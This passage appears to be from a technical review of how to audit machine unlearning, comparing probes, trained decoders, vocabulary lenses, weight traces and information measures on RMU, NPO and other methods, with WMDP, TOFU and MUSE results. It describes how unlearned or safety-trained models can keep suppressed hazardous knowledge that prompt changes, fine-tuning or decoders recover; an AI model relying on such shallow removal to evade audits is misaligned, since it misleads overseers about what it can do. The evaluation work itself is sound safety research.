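The unlearned model could also still answer questions. It did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia, and on two-choice questions the gap between the models was much smaller than GPT-4's judgements had suggested. A better question-answering test would therefore have revealed most of what the probes found. The WMDP models are a harder case because their question-answering scores did collapse.

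### How RMU works

Li and colleagues used the RMU method on Zephyr-7B to interfere with its computation early. They trained the model so that hazardous text would produce useless activations at layer 7 of 32.

Before training, they drew a random vector u of length one, which then stayed fixed. Let h_new(t) be the activation at the chosen layer for token t in the model being trained, and h_old(t) the activation in a frozen copy of the original. The forget loss, averaged over the tokens of hazardous text, is the squared distance from a multiple of u:

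forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c · u‖²

It falls as all hazardous text, whatever it describes, moves towards the same point. The constant c sets how far out that point lies. The retain loss, averaged over ordinary text, keeps everything else where it was:

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

For Zephyr, c was 6.5 and α, the weight on the retain loss, was 1,200. The updates changed only the feed-forward networks in layers 5, 6 and 7, so the other 29 layers kept their original weights.

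Li and colleagues think the length of the target vector matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, and they found that it worked because it made the activations larger. Later layers apparently cannot process vectors that large.

The biology forget set contained the research papers on which the exam questions were based, and the cybersecurity forget set contained passages from GitHub. The retain set came from Wikipedia. Training never used the exam questions themselves.

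| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

After RMU, Zephyr's MMLU score fell slightly overall but much more in some subjects close to the hazardous ones. Its score on MMLU's ordinary virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. College biology fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. RMU seems to respond to a text's topic, and it blocks harmless facts about viruses along with the dangerous ones.

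### The probe that found almost nothing

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model still contained the answers. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict which of the four options was correct, using half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity for training and the other half for testing. The probe did only slightly better than guessing in both subjects and at both model sizes they tried. They concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the knowledge. Elsewhere in the paper they were less sure, writing that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers.

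How much could this test have detected? WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so about 637 were left for testing. For a probe that guesses among four options, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 637) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. Guessing would therefore give a score between about 21.6% and 28.4% in 95% of tests. The 1,987 cybersecurity questions reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. Someone who looked only at the best of 32 layers should expect about 28.5% in biology from guessing alone, if the layers were independent. The test set was large enough to rule out an accuracy of 40%, but a score of 27% or 28% would mean very little.

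The small training set is a more serious limitation. The probe learned a weight for each of the 4,096 entries in Zephyr's activations from only about 636 biology questions, few enough to fit perfectly using coincidental patterns. A real signal may therefore have contributed little to the learned weights.

A simplified case gives an idea of the cost. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the activations vary equally in all d directions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average activations for the two labels are a distance δ apart. A probe that already had the ideal direction would be right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A real probe has to estimate that direction. If it takes the difference between the two averages over n training examples, it adds a small random error in every one of the d directions, and its accuracy drops to about

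Φ( δ² / (2 √(δ² + 4d/n)) )

With δ = 1, the ideal probe would be right 69% of the time, but one trained on 636 examples in 4,096 dimensions would be right only 54% of the time. With a stronger signal, δ = 2, accuracy would fall from 84% to 64%. Ten times as many training examples would raise the trained probe's accuracy at δ = 1 from 54% to 60%.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and penalizing large weights helps, so the true loss was probably smaller. But Li and colleagues had four labels, with only about 160 training questions for each. Their probe could easily have missed a weak signal and might have missed a moderate one.

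The choice of label may also have hidden some remaining knowledge. The correct options to two different questions often have nothing in common except their position in the list, so a four-way probe works only if the model has connected the right answer with its position or letter. A model might represent a fact about a virus without making that connection. Probes like those of Ye and colleagues, which judge one proposed answer at a time, do not require it.

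### The same probe on other methods

Running the same kind of probe where the knowledge is known to be present is a good way to check a negative result. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families, using biology questions from WMDP. They examined the models' answers and output scores, and trained linear probes on the activations at each layer.

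The most useful comparison is between RMU and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), both applied to Zephyr. The original model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, and each unlearned version got about 30% right. After RMU, probes again recovered no meaningful information. After ELM, one change to the prompt that left the question intact raised the model's accuracy to 57.3%, and probe accuracy rose too. The RMU version showed no such recovery.

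This result makes it less likely that Li and colleagues' probes failed only because linear probes are too weak for the task. On the same benchmark and the same 7-billion-parameter model, probes could find biology knowledge when the activations contained it. The result also shows how much a probe's findings depend on the prompt. An auditor who tested the ELM model only with the standard exam format would have underestimated how much knowledge it retained.

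Across reworded prompts, only about 40% of the RMU model's answers were in a valid format, a single letter from A to D. The rest were refusals, explanations or gibberish, which Jang and colleagues scored as guesses with a 25% chance of being correct. About 40% of the valid answers were correct, which gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%, matching the overall score. RMU may have blocked some questions almost completely and others only partly, or the questions that still produced valid answers may just have been easier or answerable from general knowledge. Testing a probe on all questions together would obscure this difference, so it would be useful for an auditor to report the probe's accuracy separately for questions with valid and invalid answers.

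Kaleem found a similar pattern in smaller models trained on invented birth cities. At the last layer of Qwen3, probes separated the deliberately suppressed models from the reference model with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88, so they could detect hidden facts. After RMU, the probes picked the right city for 10% of the people, the same share as in the reference model, although the RMU model relearned the facts much faster.

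### Why RMU leaves so little to read

The forget loss may explain why probes fail on RMU. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes the method as collapsing the activations of all forget-set text to a single point. It also proves that whenever RMU's loss is small, a measure of how strongly the activations depend on the next token is small too.

In the extreme case, every hazardous token would produce exactly the vector c · u at layer 7. No probe on that layer, linear or nonlinear, could then distinguish a question about one virus from a question about another, because their hazardous tokens would have identical activations. Probes on later layers would fail too, since those layers compute their activations from layer 7's output.

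RMU leaves the weights of the later layers unchanged. If some of the facts are stored there, as they probably are, the model may still have them but be unable to retrieve them, because those layers no longer receive usable activations. A probe would find nothing whether the facts were erased or only irretrievable. RMU could therefore pass a probing test at every layer without erasing much from the weights. This fits Li and colleagues' suspicion of obfuscation and their finding that further training restored the cybersecurity score.

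In actual training, activations on exam questions probably stay well short of complete collapse, because the retain loss opposes the forget loss and the questions differ from the research papers used in training. Small differences between the activations may survive, but a linear probe with 636 examples is a poor tool for finding them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that a trained text decoder can succeed on models that fail every multiple-choice question.

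Probes on the layers before the intervention can't test the effect of unlearning either, because layers 1 to 4 of the RMU model produce exactly the same activations as those of the original Zephyr. If a probe finds no answers there, the original model probably had not computed them by that point.

### When only the last step changes

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning that acts at the other end of the network. They made image classifiers forget whole categories of pictures, then compared each classifier's own accuracy on those categories with that of a new linear probe on its last layer of features, the image model's equivalent of activations. They trained the probe on labelled pictures from every category, including the forgotten ones.

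The table below shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten categories. Every unlearned model in the table scored at most 5.5% on those categories when it gave its own answers.

| Model | CIFAR-10, one category | CIFAR-100, one category | Tiny ImageNet, 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
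| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| Reference model | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |

The random-labels method trains the network to give arbitrary answers for the pictures it is meant to forget. SCRUB trains it to disagree with the original model on those pictures, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. Some probe scores are almost as high as before unlearning.

Gao and colleagues trace this to the network's final step. In a well-trained classifier, the feature vectors of pictures in one category cluster around their average, and the final layer has a weight vector for each category that points toward its cluster. The network assigns a picture to the category whose weight vector best matches the picture's features. After unlearning, the forgotten pictures still formed a cluster, but the weight vector for their category no longer pointed toward it.

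They also prove that this is enough to make forgetting look perfect. Suppose the clusters are ideally tight and evenly spread, and do not move during unlearning. Gradient ascent then changes the forgotten category's weight vector to −(1 − γ)μ, with γ between 0 and 1, which points directly away from that category's pictures. Its cosine similarity with them is −1, the lowest possible value. Every other category has a higher similarity, so a network that picks the best match by cosine never assigns those pictures to the forgotten category.

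Gao and colleagues confirmed experimentally that training only the final layer can make a model stop classifying a category correctly. On CIFAR-10, they applied the random-labels method to that layer and froze the rest of the network, so the features were exactly those of the original model. Accuracy was 0% on the forgotten category and 93.4% on the others, slightly better than the 92.9% they got by training every layer.

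RMU disrupts the computation before the model has worked out an answer, whereas the methods used on the image models can succeed by breaking only the final step, which reads out an answer the network has already computed. A probe on the last layer of features replaces that step with a working one, so it does well on the image models and badly on models unlearned with RMU.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that linear probes could often predict the answers that chat models initially refused to give, with correlations above 0.8 in some cases. As with the image models, training a model to refuse apparently leaves much of the refused information where a linear probe can find it.

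The reference model in the last row of the table complicates the argument about images. It never saw the forgotten categories in training, yet a probe identified them with 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the probe was more accurate on the reference model than on the original or any of the unlearned models in the table. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer. A network that has learned to recognise trucks and ships has features that also help to describe an aeroplane, and the probe learns the missing category from the labelled pictures used to train it.

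A high probe score alone therefore doesn't show that an image model has retained anything, but a higher score than the reference model's is some evidence that it has. On Tiny ImageNet, the probe scored 24 to 27 points higher on the three unlearned models than on the reference model, and on CIFAR-10 it scored 15 points higher on the random-labels model. The original training had left a trace in those models. On CIFAR-100, with one forgotten category, there was no sign of a trace.

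This problem is less severe for probes that predict the answers to factual questions, because they cannot learn the test facts from their training questions. Probes that predict whether a text belongs to the forget set are more affected, since they can learn directly from the texts.

### Would a model that never saw the texts score as well?

Goel and colleagues trained probes to detect forget-set membership in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU and MUSE: gradient ascent without a retain loss, gradient ascent with one, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and RMU. On Llama, a linear probe could still detect membership after all five, even when the standard output-based score suggested successful forgetting.

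Goel and colleagues estimated how much information about membership the original and unlearned models shared, and found that the amount differed between unlearning methods. For Llama on TOFU, the estimate was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. RMU also had the lowest estimate for Gemma and Qwen. This result agrees with the failure of the WMDP probes, although the two tests used different labels.

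Differences between the texts themselves may explain some of the membership that probes detect. In MUSE's book task, the forget set consists of the novels, while the retain set comes from a fan encyclopaedia about them. If a probe has to tell these apart, it can do so from the activations of almost any language model, because novels and encyclopaedia entries are written in different styles.

TOFU avoids this difference in style, since all its authors are invented and all its questions have the same form. But in one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the probe on the original model gave a question about a retained author a 9% probability of belonging to the forget set, and a question about a forget-set author 95%. The original model had trained on both authors in the same way, with nothing to mark one of them for later removal, so the probe must have used something in the text, most likely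 the authors' names. If some of TOFU's 20 questions about an author were in the probe's training set and others in its test set, the probe could have learned which names belonged to which group.

If the probe were relying on names or style, it should also succeed on a reference model, which was never trained on text about the forget-set authors but can still represent their names. Goel and colleagues' estimate for the reference model was near zero (0.002 bits for Llama), which suggests that the probe relied on neither. But such a low value is surprising, because the reference model was trained on the retained authors and not on the others, so familiarity alone should have helped a probe separate the two groups.

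These results are hard to reconcile without more detail about how the probes got their answers right. The test would be better if it kept all 20 questions about an author on the same side of the split and compared the same probe's AUROC on the original, unlearned and reference models. If the probe then scored near 0.5 on the original model, its earlier success would have come from recognising authors rather than from detecting what the model remembered about them.

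## Trained decoders, vocabulary readouts and information measures

A linear probe assigns one of the labels the auditor fixed in advance, such as the four options of an exam question. An activation may contain an answer in a form those labels don't capture, and the clean probing results for RMU do not rule this out. Researchers have therefore built tools that extract more than a label from an activation.

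| Reader | What goes in | What the auditor trains | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative decoder | Activations at one layer | A new output head, on forget-set questions and answers | A written answer |
| Vocabulary readout | Activations at one layer | A translation matrix, on general text | A list of words, which a judge then labels |
| Parameter projection | Weights, with no prompt | Nothing | The words each weight vector promotes |
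| Information decomposition | Activations from the original and unlearned models | Two probes, on labelled text | An amount of shared information, in bits |

### A decoder that writes out the answer

The output head is the large matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues attach a copy of this head to each layer of an unlearned model. They train each copy on 80% of the forget-set questions to predict the tokens of the correct answer, keeping the rest of the model frozen, and then use it to generate answers to the other 20%.

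At each token, the new head is still a linear classifier, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. Unlike an ordinary probe, it can produce any answer, so the auditor doesn't have to supply options. It is also far larger. For Zephyr-7B, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, while a four-way linear probe on the same model has about 16,000.

The first test used TOFU and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A separate language model checked whether each written answer implied the true one. After nearly every unlearning method, including RMU, the decoders recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the models' own answers. Those answers still passed the check on 16% to 19% of questions after NPO, SimNPO and RMU, compared with 27% before unlearning.

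The contrast was sharper on MUSE's news articles. When continuing articles from its training data, the original Llama-2-7B had a text-overlap score of 56.3, which NPO cut to 0.3. Decoders still recovered significant parts of the articles from several layers. They also answered questions about the news better than the models did, but only from the final layers. For example, when asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the NPO model answered 2004, while a decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

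For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the options from the biology questions and had a language model grade the written answers from 1 to 4. RMU was the most successful method on the multiple-choice exam, with a score of 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. The decoders reversed that order and recovered substantially more from the RMU model. RMU had passed linear probing on the same base model.

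The decoders' success suggests that RMU did not collapse the activations for hazardous text to a single point. Whether the remaining differences reflect retained knowledge depends on what the decoders learned during their own training.

### What the decoder may have learned for itself

The paper doesn't mention keeping all 20 questions about a TOFU author on the same side of its 80/20 split. With a random split, roughly 16 of them would go into training and 4 into the test. If one training answer mentions that the author writes crime novels, the decoder can associate the author's name with crime and use that to answer a test question about the author's genre. This works even if the unlearned model represents only the author's name. The news questions and the WMDP questions may overlap in the same way, since several can concern one article or one virus.

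Grading adds another difficulty on WMDP. After RMU, a model tends to write gibberish about biology, which scores zero. A new head trained on hundreds of biology answers will at least learn the right style and vocabulary, and a grader that gives partial credit may give points for those alone.

Training the same decoders on a reference model would show how much of the score comes from this kind of learning, but Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report doing this. Their comparison with the original model gives an upper bound for the decoder's score but no lower bound. They treat the leakage as real and propose a training method called PARS to reduce it.

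*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a related study, does include a standard for successful removal, a "gold-standard" model with which it compares several unlearned ones. After one form of gradient ascent, a model gave nonsensical answers when asked for people's postcodes and got a perfect score for forgetting. The researchers recovered 97% of the postcodes by examining only the relevant output scores. Because the information was still present in those scores, an auditor could have found it without training a decoder on the activations.

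### How an output can be silent while the layer before it is not

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a theorem about the opposite case, in which even the output scores reveal nothing. It relies on the fact that adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels.

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens and activations with two entries, r₁ and r₂. Let the output head compute the scores

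2r₁ + r₂, r₂ and −r₁ + r₂

Raising r₂ raises all three scores equally, so with r₁ = 1 the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4% whatever the value of r₂. Suppose the earlier layers set r₂ to 1 when a virus infects bats and to −1 when it infects birds. The output is identical in both cases, but anyone who reads r₂ can tell which animal the virus infects.

The theorem generalises this to directions that are nearly invisible at the output. Let v be a direction of length one in the space of activations and W the output head. Moving one unit along v changes the token scores by Wv. The direction is ε-insensitive if all those changes lie within ε of some common value. Let S be the correct answer, R the last activation, Z the token the model produces and C the text it has read so far. Along v, the activation has an average position μ_S for each answer, with random scatter of variance τ² around it. The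 theorem then gives two bounds, in natural-log units:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S) / τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a normal distribution. The first bound therefore grows with the activation's signal-to-noise ratio. This bound depends on the layers before the output head, while ε depends only on the head. If unlearning reduces ε to zero, the second bound also falls to zero, but the first does not change.

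The first bound is zero when the answer has finitely many possible values, as with a year, a city or one of four options. The bound uses entropy power, N = e^(2h) / (2πe), where h is differential entropy. In these cases μ_S also has finitely many values, so h is minus infinity, N is zero and the bound becomes ½ log 1 = 0. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the activation. It works only if S is continuous, like a point in a space of meanings.

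The conclusion holds without the theorem. Suppose the activations for two equally likely answers are centred at +1 and −1 along v, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation 0.5. A decoder that uses the sign to pick the answer is wrong 2.3% of the time, so by Fano's inequality the activation carries at least 0.84 bits of information about the answer.

The second bound is of limited use because it measures only what the output adds once the prompt is known. When a question has only one right answer, the prompt already determines S, so this quantity is zero even for a model that answers correctly. The theorem also assumes scatter independent of the prompt, but a network in ordinary use computes its activations deterministically from the prompt. The three-token example has neither problem and is enough to prove the main point.

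It is still unclear how often real unlearning works like this. The closest examples are the image classifiers that unlearned a category through changes to their final layer alone. RMU works differently, since it intervenes at layer 7 and leaves the output head unchanged. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute their results mainly to insensitive output heads, but they don't report ε for any unlearned model.

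### Translating activations into words

A trained decoder may pick up answers from the questions used to train it. A reader fitted only on general text avoids that. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output head directly to a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, from the research that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents, first estimates what the remaining layers would do. It computes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final activation and averages this over many texts to get a matrix J_ℓ. For an activation h, the word scores are

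scores = W · normalise(J_ℓ h)

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, use this lens to ask whether two models that refuse equally often can differ internally. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training on 1,000 examples. They first trained another copy on harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated the procedure three times at each size. After training, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

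Yang and colleagues then ran 800 harmful prompts through both copies and read every layer at four points in the model's reply. At each point they kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. They used a language model to judge whether each token named something concrete and relevant to the request, and then what role it played. They gave it only the prompt, the type of hazard and the token, without identifying which copy the token came from. The final count includes harmful goals and the means of achieving them, but excludes words for recognising or preventing danger.

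To check the judge, a human annotator, also unaware of the source, rated 700 prompt-token pairs. The annotator confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms (97.3%) that the judge had marked as concrete. This is good evidence that the words the judge counts do name hazards, but it doesn't show how many the judge missed. The check also didn't test the assignment of roles, which the final count depends on too.

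The copies that had earlier received harmful training had slightly more harmful words in their middle and later layers. Yang and colleagues then gave both copies the same new harmful training and measured how often each complied.

| Model | Extra harmful words per list of 20 | Compliance after 200 harmful examples, safety training only | Compliance after 200 harmful examples, harmful training first |
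|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.11 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.07 | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The difference in words is small, about one extra word in every nine lists even for the 4-billion-parameter model, and its size depends as much on the lens as on the models. In one run per size, the Jacobian lens gave differences of 0.10 to 0.12, while the plain logit lens gave 0.05 and 0.04 for the two larger models and essentially nothing for the smallest. When both copies shared a lens fitted to the model before either kind of training, the differences rose to between 0.14 and 0.30. The direction of the difference was mostly consistent.

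The behavioural difference is easier to see, and it shows that the earlier harmful training still had an effect. The difference faded in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the two copies were level after 800 examples, but persisted in the largest model. The paper describes a regression to test whether the word counts predict this vulnerability but gives no result for it, so an auditor can't yet use a high count to predict the vulnerability.

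The readout has a more basic limit as a test for residual knowledge. Neither copy went through unlearning, so both presumably kept whatever they had learned about hazards in their original training. The words it finds are also ordinary. In one illustrative case, where the model refused a prompt, "phishing" appeared in 5 of the lens's 72 lists for that prompt. Finding that word doesn't show that the model knows how to do harm. A technical fact often consists of a number, a sequence of steps or a relation between two things, which a list of single tokens can't easily express.

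### Reading the weights without a prompt

Every method described so far depends on the auditor's choice of prompts. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead examine the weights directly in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

They use the fact that the output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_k v_k

The vectors v are part of the model's weights. The coefficients m depend on the text and determine how strongly each vector contributes. Multiplying a vector by the output head gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens sometimes share an obvious theme. For vector 10,513 in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, they include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry".

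Llama-2-7B has 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded the least promising, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the others expressed a concept, and reviewed the best by hand. They then added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, each tied to one concept.

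They then unlearned the concepts with several methods and checked how this affected the vectors. The table gives some results for Llama. Token overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The last two columns measure how closely the model's answers match its original ones, with 1 meaning no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
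|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| MEMIT | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Needle | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

MEMIT edits feed-forward weights to change particular facts, and the version used here lowers the model's confidence in them. Needle, the researchers' own method for comparison, adds noise to the one vector they had already located and then applies unlearning training to that vector alone.

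Gradient ascent and NPO changed the answers drastically but left the vectors almost untouched. The model seems to have used the vectors less. On questions about ten of the concepts, the average coefficient of the concept's vector fell from 2.50 in the original model to 2.14 after gradient ascent and to 1.42 after another fine-tuning method. Some adversarial prompts raised the coefficients again.

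These results support suppression over erasure for the concepts tested, but Hong and colleagues chose concepts that had a clear vector of their own, and many may not. They also looked only at feed-forward networks, though attention can store facts too. Needle's results show that one vector does not hold all of a model's knowledge of a concept. Needle removed the vector's associations, yet answers about the concept kept nearly half their similarity to the originals. Answers about other concepts degraded almost as much.

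The test has a different weakness when used to evaluate RMU. On Zephyr, RMU changed only layers 5 to 7, while the 285 vectors lie in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 8 to 28 of OLMo. Applying RMU to Llama and OLMo at layers 5 to 7 would leave every vector unchanged, so the test would be certain to show complete retention. The knowledge might indeed remain in the weights, but the result wouldn't show whether any input could still elicit it. A reference model wouldn't help much either, because there is no reason to expect vector 10,513 in a separately trained network to represent the same concept.

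### Information the two models share

Goel and colleagues use partial information decomposition to estimate how much information about forget-set membership survives unlearning. This method divides the information that two sources give about a label into parts.

Let Y be membership, B the activation in the original model and U the activation in the unlearned one. Then

I(Y; B, U) = only in B + only in U + shared + joint

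If B reveals membership and U is the same for every text, all the information is in B alone. If B and U each reveal membership separately, the information is shared. Joint information is available only from B and U together. For instance, if B and U are each a random coin toss and Y records whether the two tosses match, neither toss alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it.

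Goel and colleagues call the part found only in B unlearned knowledge and the shared part residual knowledge. The parts also satisfy

I(Y; B) = only in B + shared

I(Y; U) = only in U + shared

There are four unknown parts and three equations, so fixing one part determines the others. The researchers fix the shared part by training two logistic probes on the final layer, one for each model. The probes try to predict membership, but they must also agree with each other on every text. Their joint training loss is

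½ [loss of probe on B + loss of probe on U] + β × average disagreement

A large β forces agreement. The estimate of shared information is the entropy of Y minus the average prediction loss.

Suppose half the texts belong to the forget set, so that Y has one bit of entropy. If both probes always give the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and the shared information is 0.85 bits. If U reveals nothing about Y, its probe can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%. B's probe has to match it even if B reveals everything about Y, so the loss is one bit and the shared information is zero.

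Under the equations, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to I(Y; B), which depends only on the original model, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. For Llama on TOFU, the published figures add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent, 0.67 for gradient ascent with a retain loss, 0.74 for NPO, 0.81 for SimNPO and 0.89 for RMU. These sums differ by up to 0.26 bits, so at least one must be off by 0.13 or more, which is larger than RMU's residual of 0.08 bits. The figures are therefore not reliable to two decimal places, though the ranking of the methods may still be right, since it was the same for all three model families.

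The residual figure seems to track how well attacks can recover forgotten content. Goel and colleagues compared it with the success of two such attacks, one of which uses brief fine-tuning on harmless text. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for the fine-tuning attack and 0.45 to 0.56 for the other. A standard membership test, which relies on output probabilities, correlated less strongly, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. It is therefore a useful warning sign, but some models with low residuals could still be easy to attack.

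### Why zero is not a certificate

Goel and colleagues suggest that as residual knowledge approaches zero, it could serve as "a robust certificate of unlearning". They also describe their estimate as a lower bound on the true value and argue that this suits an audit, because a high score proves that information remains. The argument is sound for high scores, at least if the probes agree and the auditor measures their loss on new text. With a finite β, the probes can still disagree somewhat, which can inflate the estimate.

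The argument fails for low scores, because a lower bound only rules out smaller values, so a bound of zero rules out nothing. Suppose the activations of both models looked like the four points labelled with the product of their coordinates, on which a logistic probe could only answer 50%. The two probes would agree perfectly, each with a loss of one bit, and the estimated residual would be zero even though both models contained the full bit.

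Even a true value of zero would not show that the unlearned model's activations carry no information about Y, because I(Y; U) also includes information found only in U. Unlearning can itself create such information by disturbing the activations on forget-set text so that the text is easy to distinguish.

The certificate would also cover only membership, and only at the final layer. An earlier layer could still encode what the forgotten texts said.

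## Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data

A probe's accuracy or a decoder's score means little without the score for a model that never saw the hazardous text. Such a model can do better than chance, the convenient baseline, because it can use general biology to rule out some options, and the wording of the questions can also help it find the answer. A reference model shares these advantages with the unlearned model and lacks only the information in the forget set.

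### Why chance is the wrong baseline

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. Zephyr scored far lower after RMU, at 31.2%, which looks more like the result of disruption than of ignorance.

The 46% also casts doubt on the linear probes that found almost nothing in that model. Even if a model never learned virology, as long as it otherwise works normally, its activations may well reveal which option is longest, and a good probe could use this to score well above 25%. A probe that stays near 25% therefore doesn't show that the model never learned virology. Either the probe was too weak to find the length cue, or the activations no longer carried it.

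To reduce such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions of the exam. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the researchers compare the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for length. Models trained on filtered data scored at chance on the second version. On the first, they scored slightly higher than models that had been trained on the material and then undergone circuit breaking, which is further training that pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.

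Probes can also detect a subject in the activations of a model that was never trained on it. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens, and the probes did only marginally worse on models trained without medical data than on an unfiltered one. The gap shrank as the models grew. Probes on the filtered models did poorly, however, at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suspect that these models mainly distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to identify medical tokens but not to tell branches of medicine apart.

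*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", tests an unlearned model by comparing it with a reference model that never saw the forget set. If the unlearned model has a capability that the reference lacks, the forget set still influences it. If both models have the capability, unlearning should have left it intact. A developer worried about misuse may still want to suppress that capability, but this is a different aim from removing what the model learned from the forget set.

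The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers forget the aeroplane category of CIFAR-10 and then trained a new linear probe on each network's last layer of features, using labelled pictures from all ten categories. One way to express the result is as a retained share:

retained share = (unlearned − baseline) / (original − baseline)

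The table applies this formula to some of their accuracies, first with chance (10%) as the baseline and then with the reference model. All four unlearned models had 0% accuracy on aeroplanes in their own outputs.

| Model | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Retained share, chance as baseline | Retained share, reference as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| POUR-P | 83.4% | 83% | 72% |
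| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 73% | 56% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 68% | 47% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 41% | 2% |
| Reference model | 45.1% | 40% | 0% |

SCRUB seems to have left two fifths of the information in place when compared with chance, but almost nothing that this probe could find when compared with the reference model. The other three methods clearly left some information under either baseline.

An auditor can't take the baseline from another study, because it depends on how the researchers trained the network and the probe. Gao and colleagues' probe scored 77.4% on their CIFAR-10 reference model, compared with 45.1% here, although both studies removed one category from the same dataset.

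### RULER, with and without a reference

A probe needs labels and training examples. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) instead compares activations directly, record by record. Cosma and Finke trained a small network with two hidden layers on each of ten public tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and heart disease. They then used four methods to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the records: gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and further training on the retain set alone. Ten random seeds per dataset gave 100 runs for each combination of method and forget-set size.

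All four methods passed the usual output tests. The models remained accurate on retained and new records. A membership inference attack uses a model's error on a record to guess whether that record was in its training data. These guesses were right about half the time on average.

RULER's main measure, M₂, requires a reference model that started from the same random seed as the original. The auditor runs each forgotten record through the unlearned model and the reference, takes the activation just before the output layer in each, and computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average over the forget set shows how closely the two models agree about the forgotten records. Since two models rarely agree perfectly even about retained records, the auditor subtracts the typical similarity on those:

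M₂ = mean similarity on forgotten records − median similarity on retained records

Zero means the unlearned model matches the reference as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones. A negative value means it matches the reference less closely on forgotten records, which Cosma and Finke interpret as residual memory.

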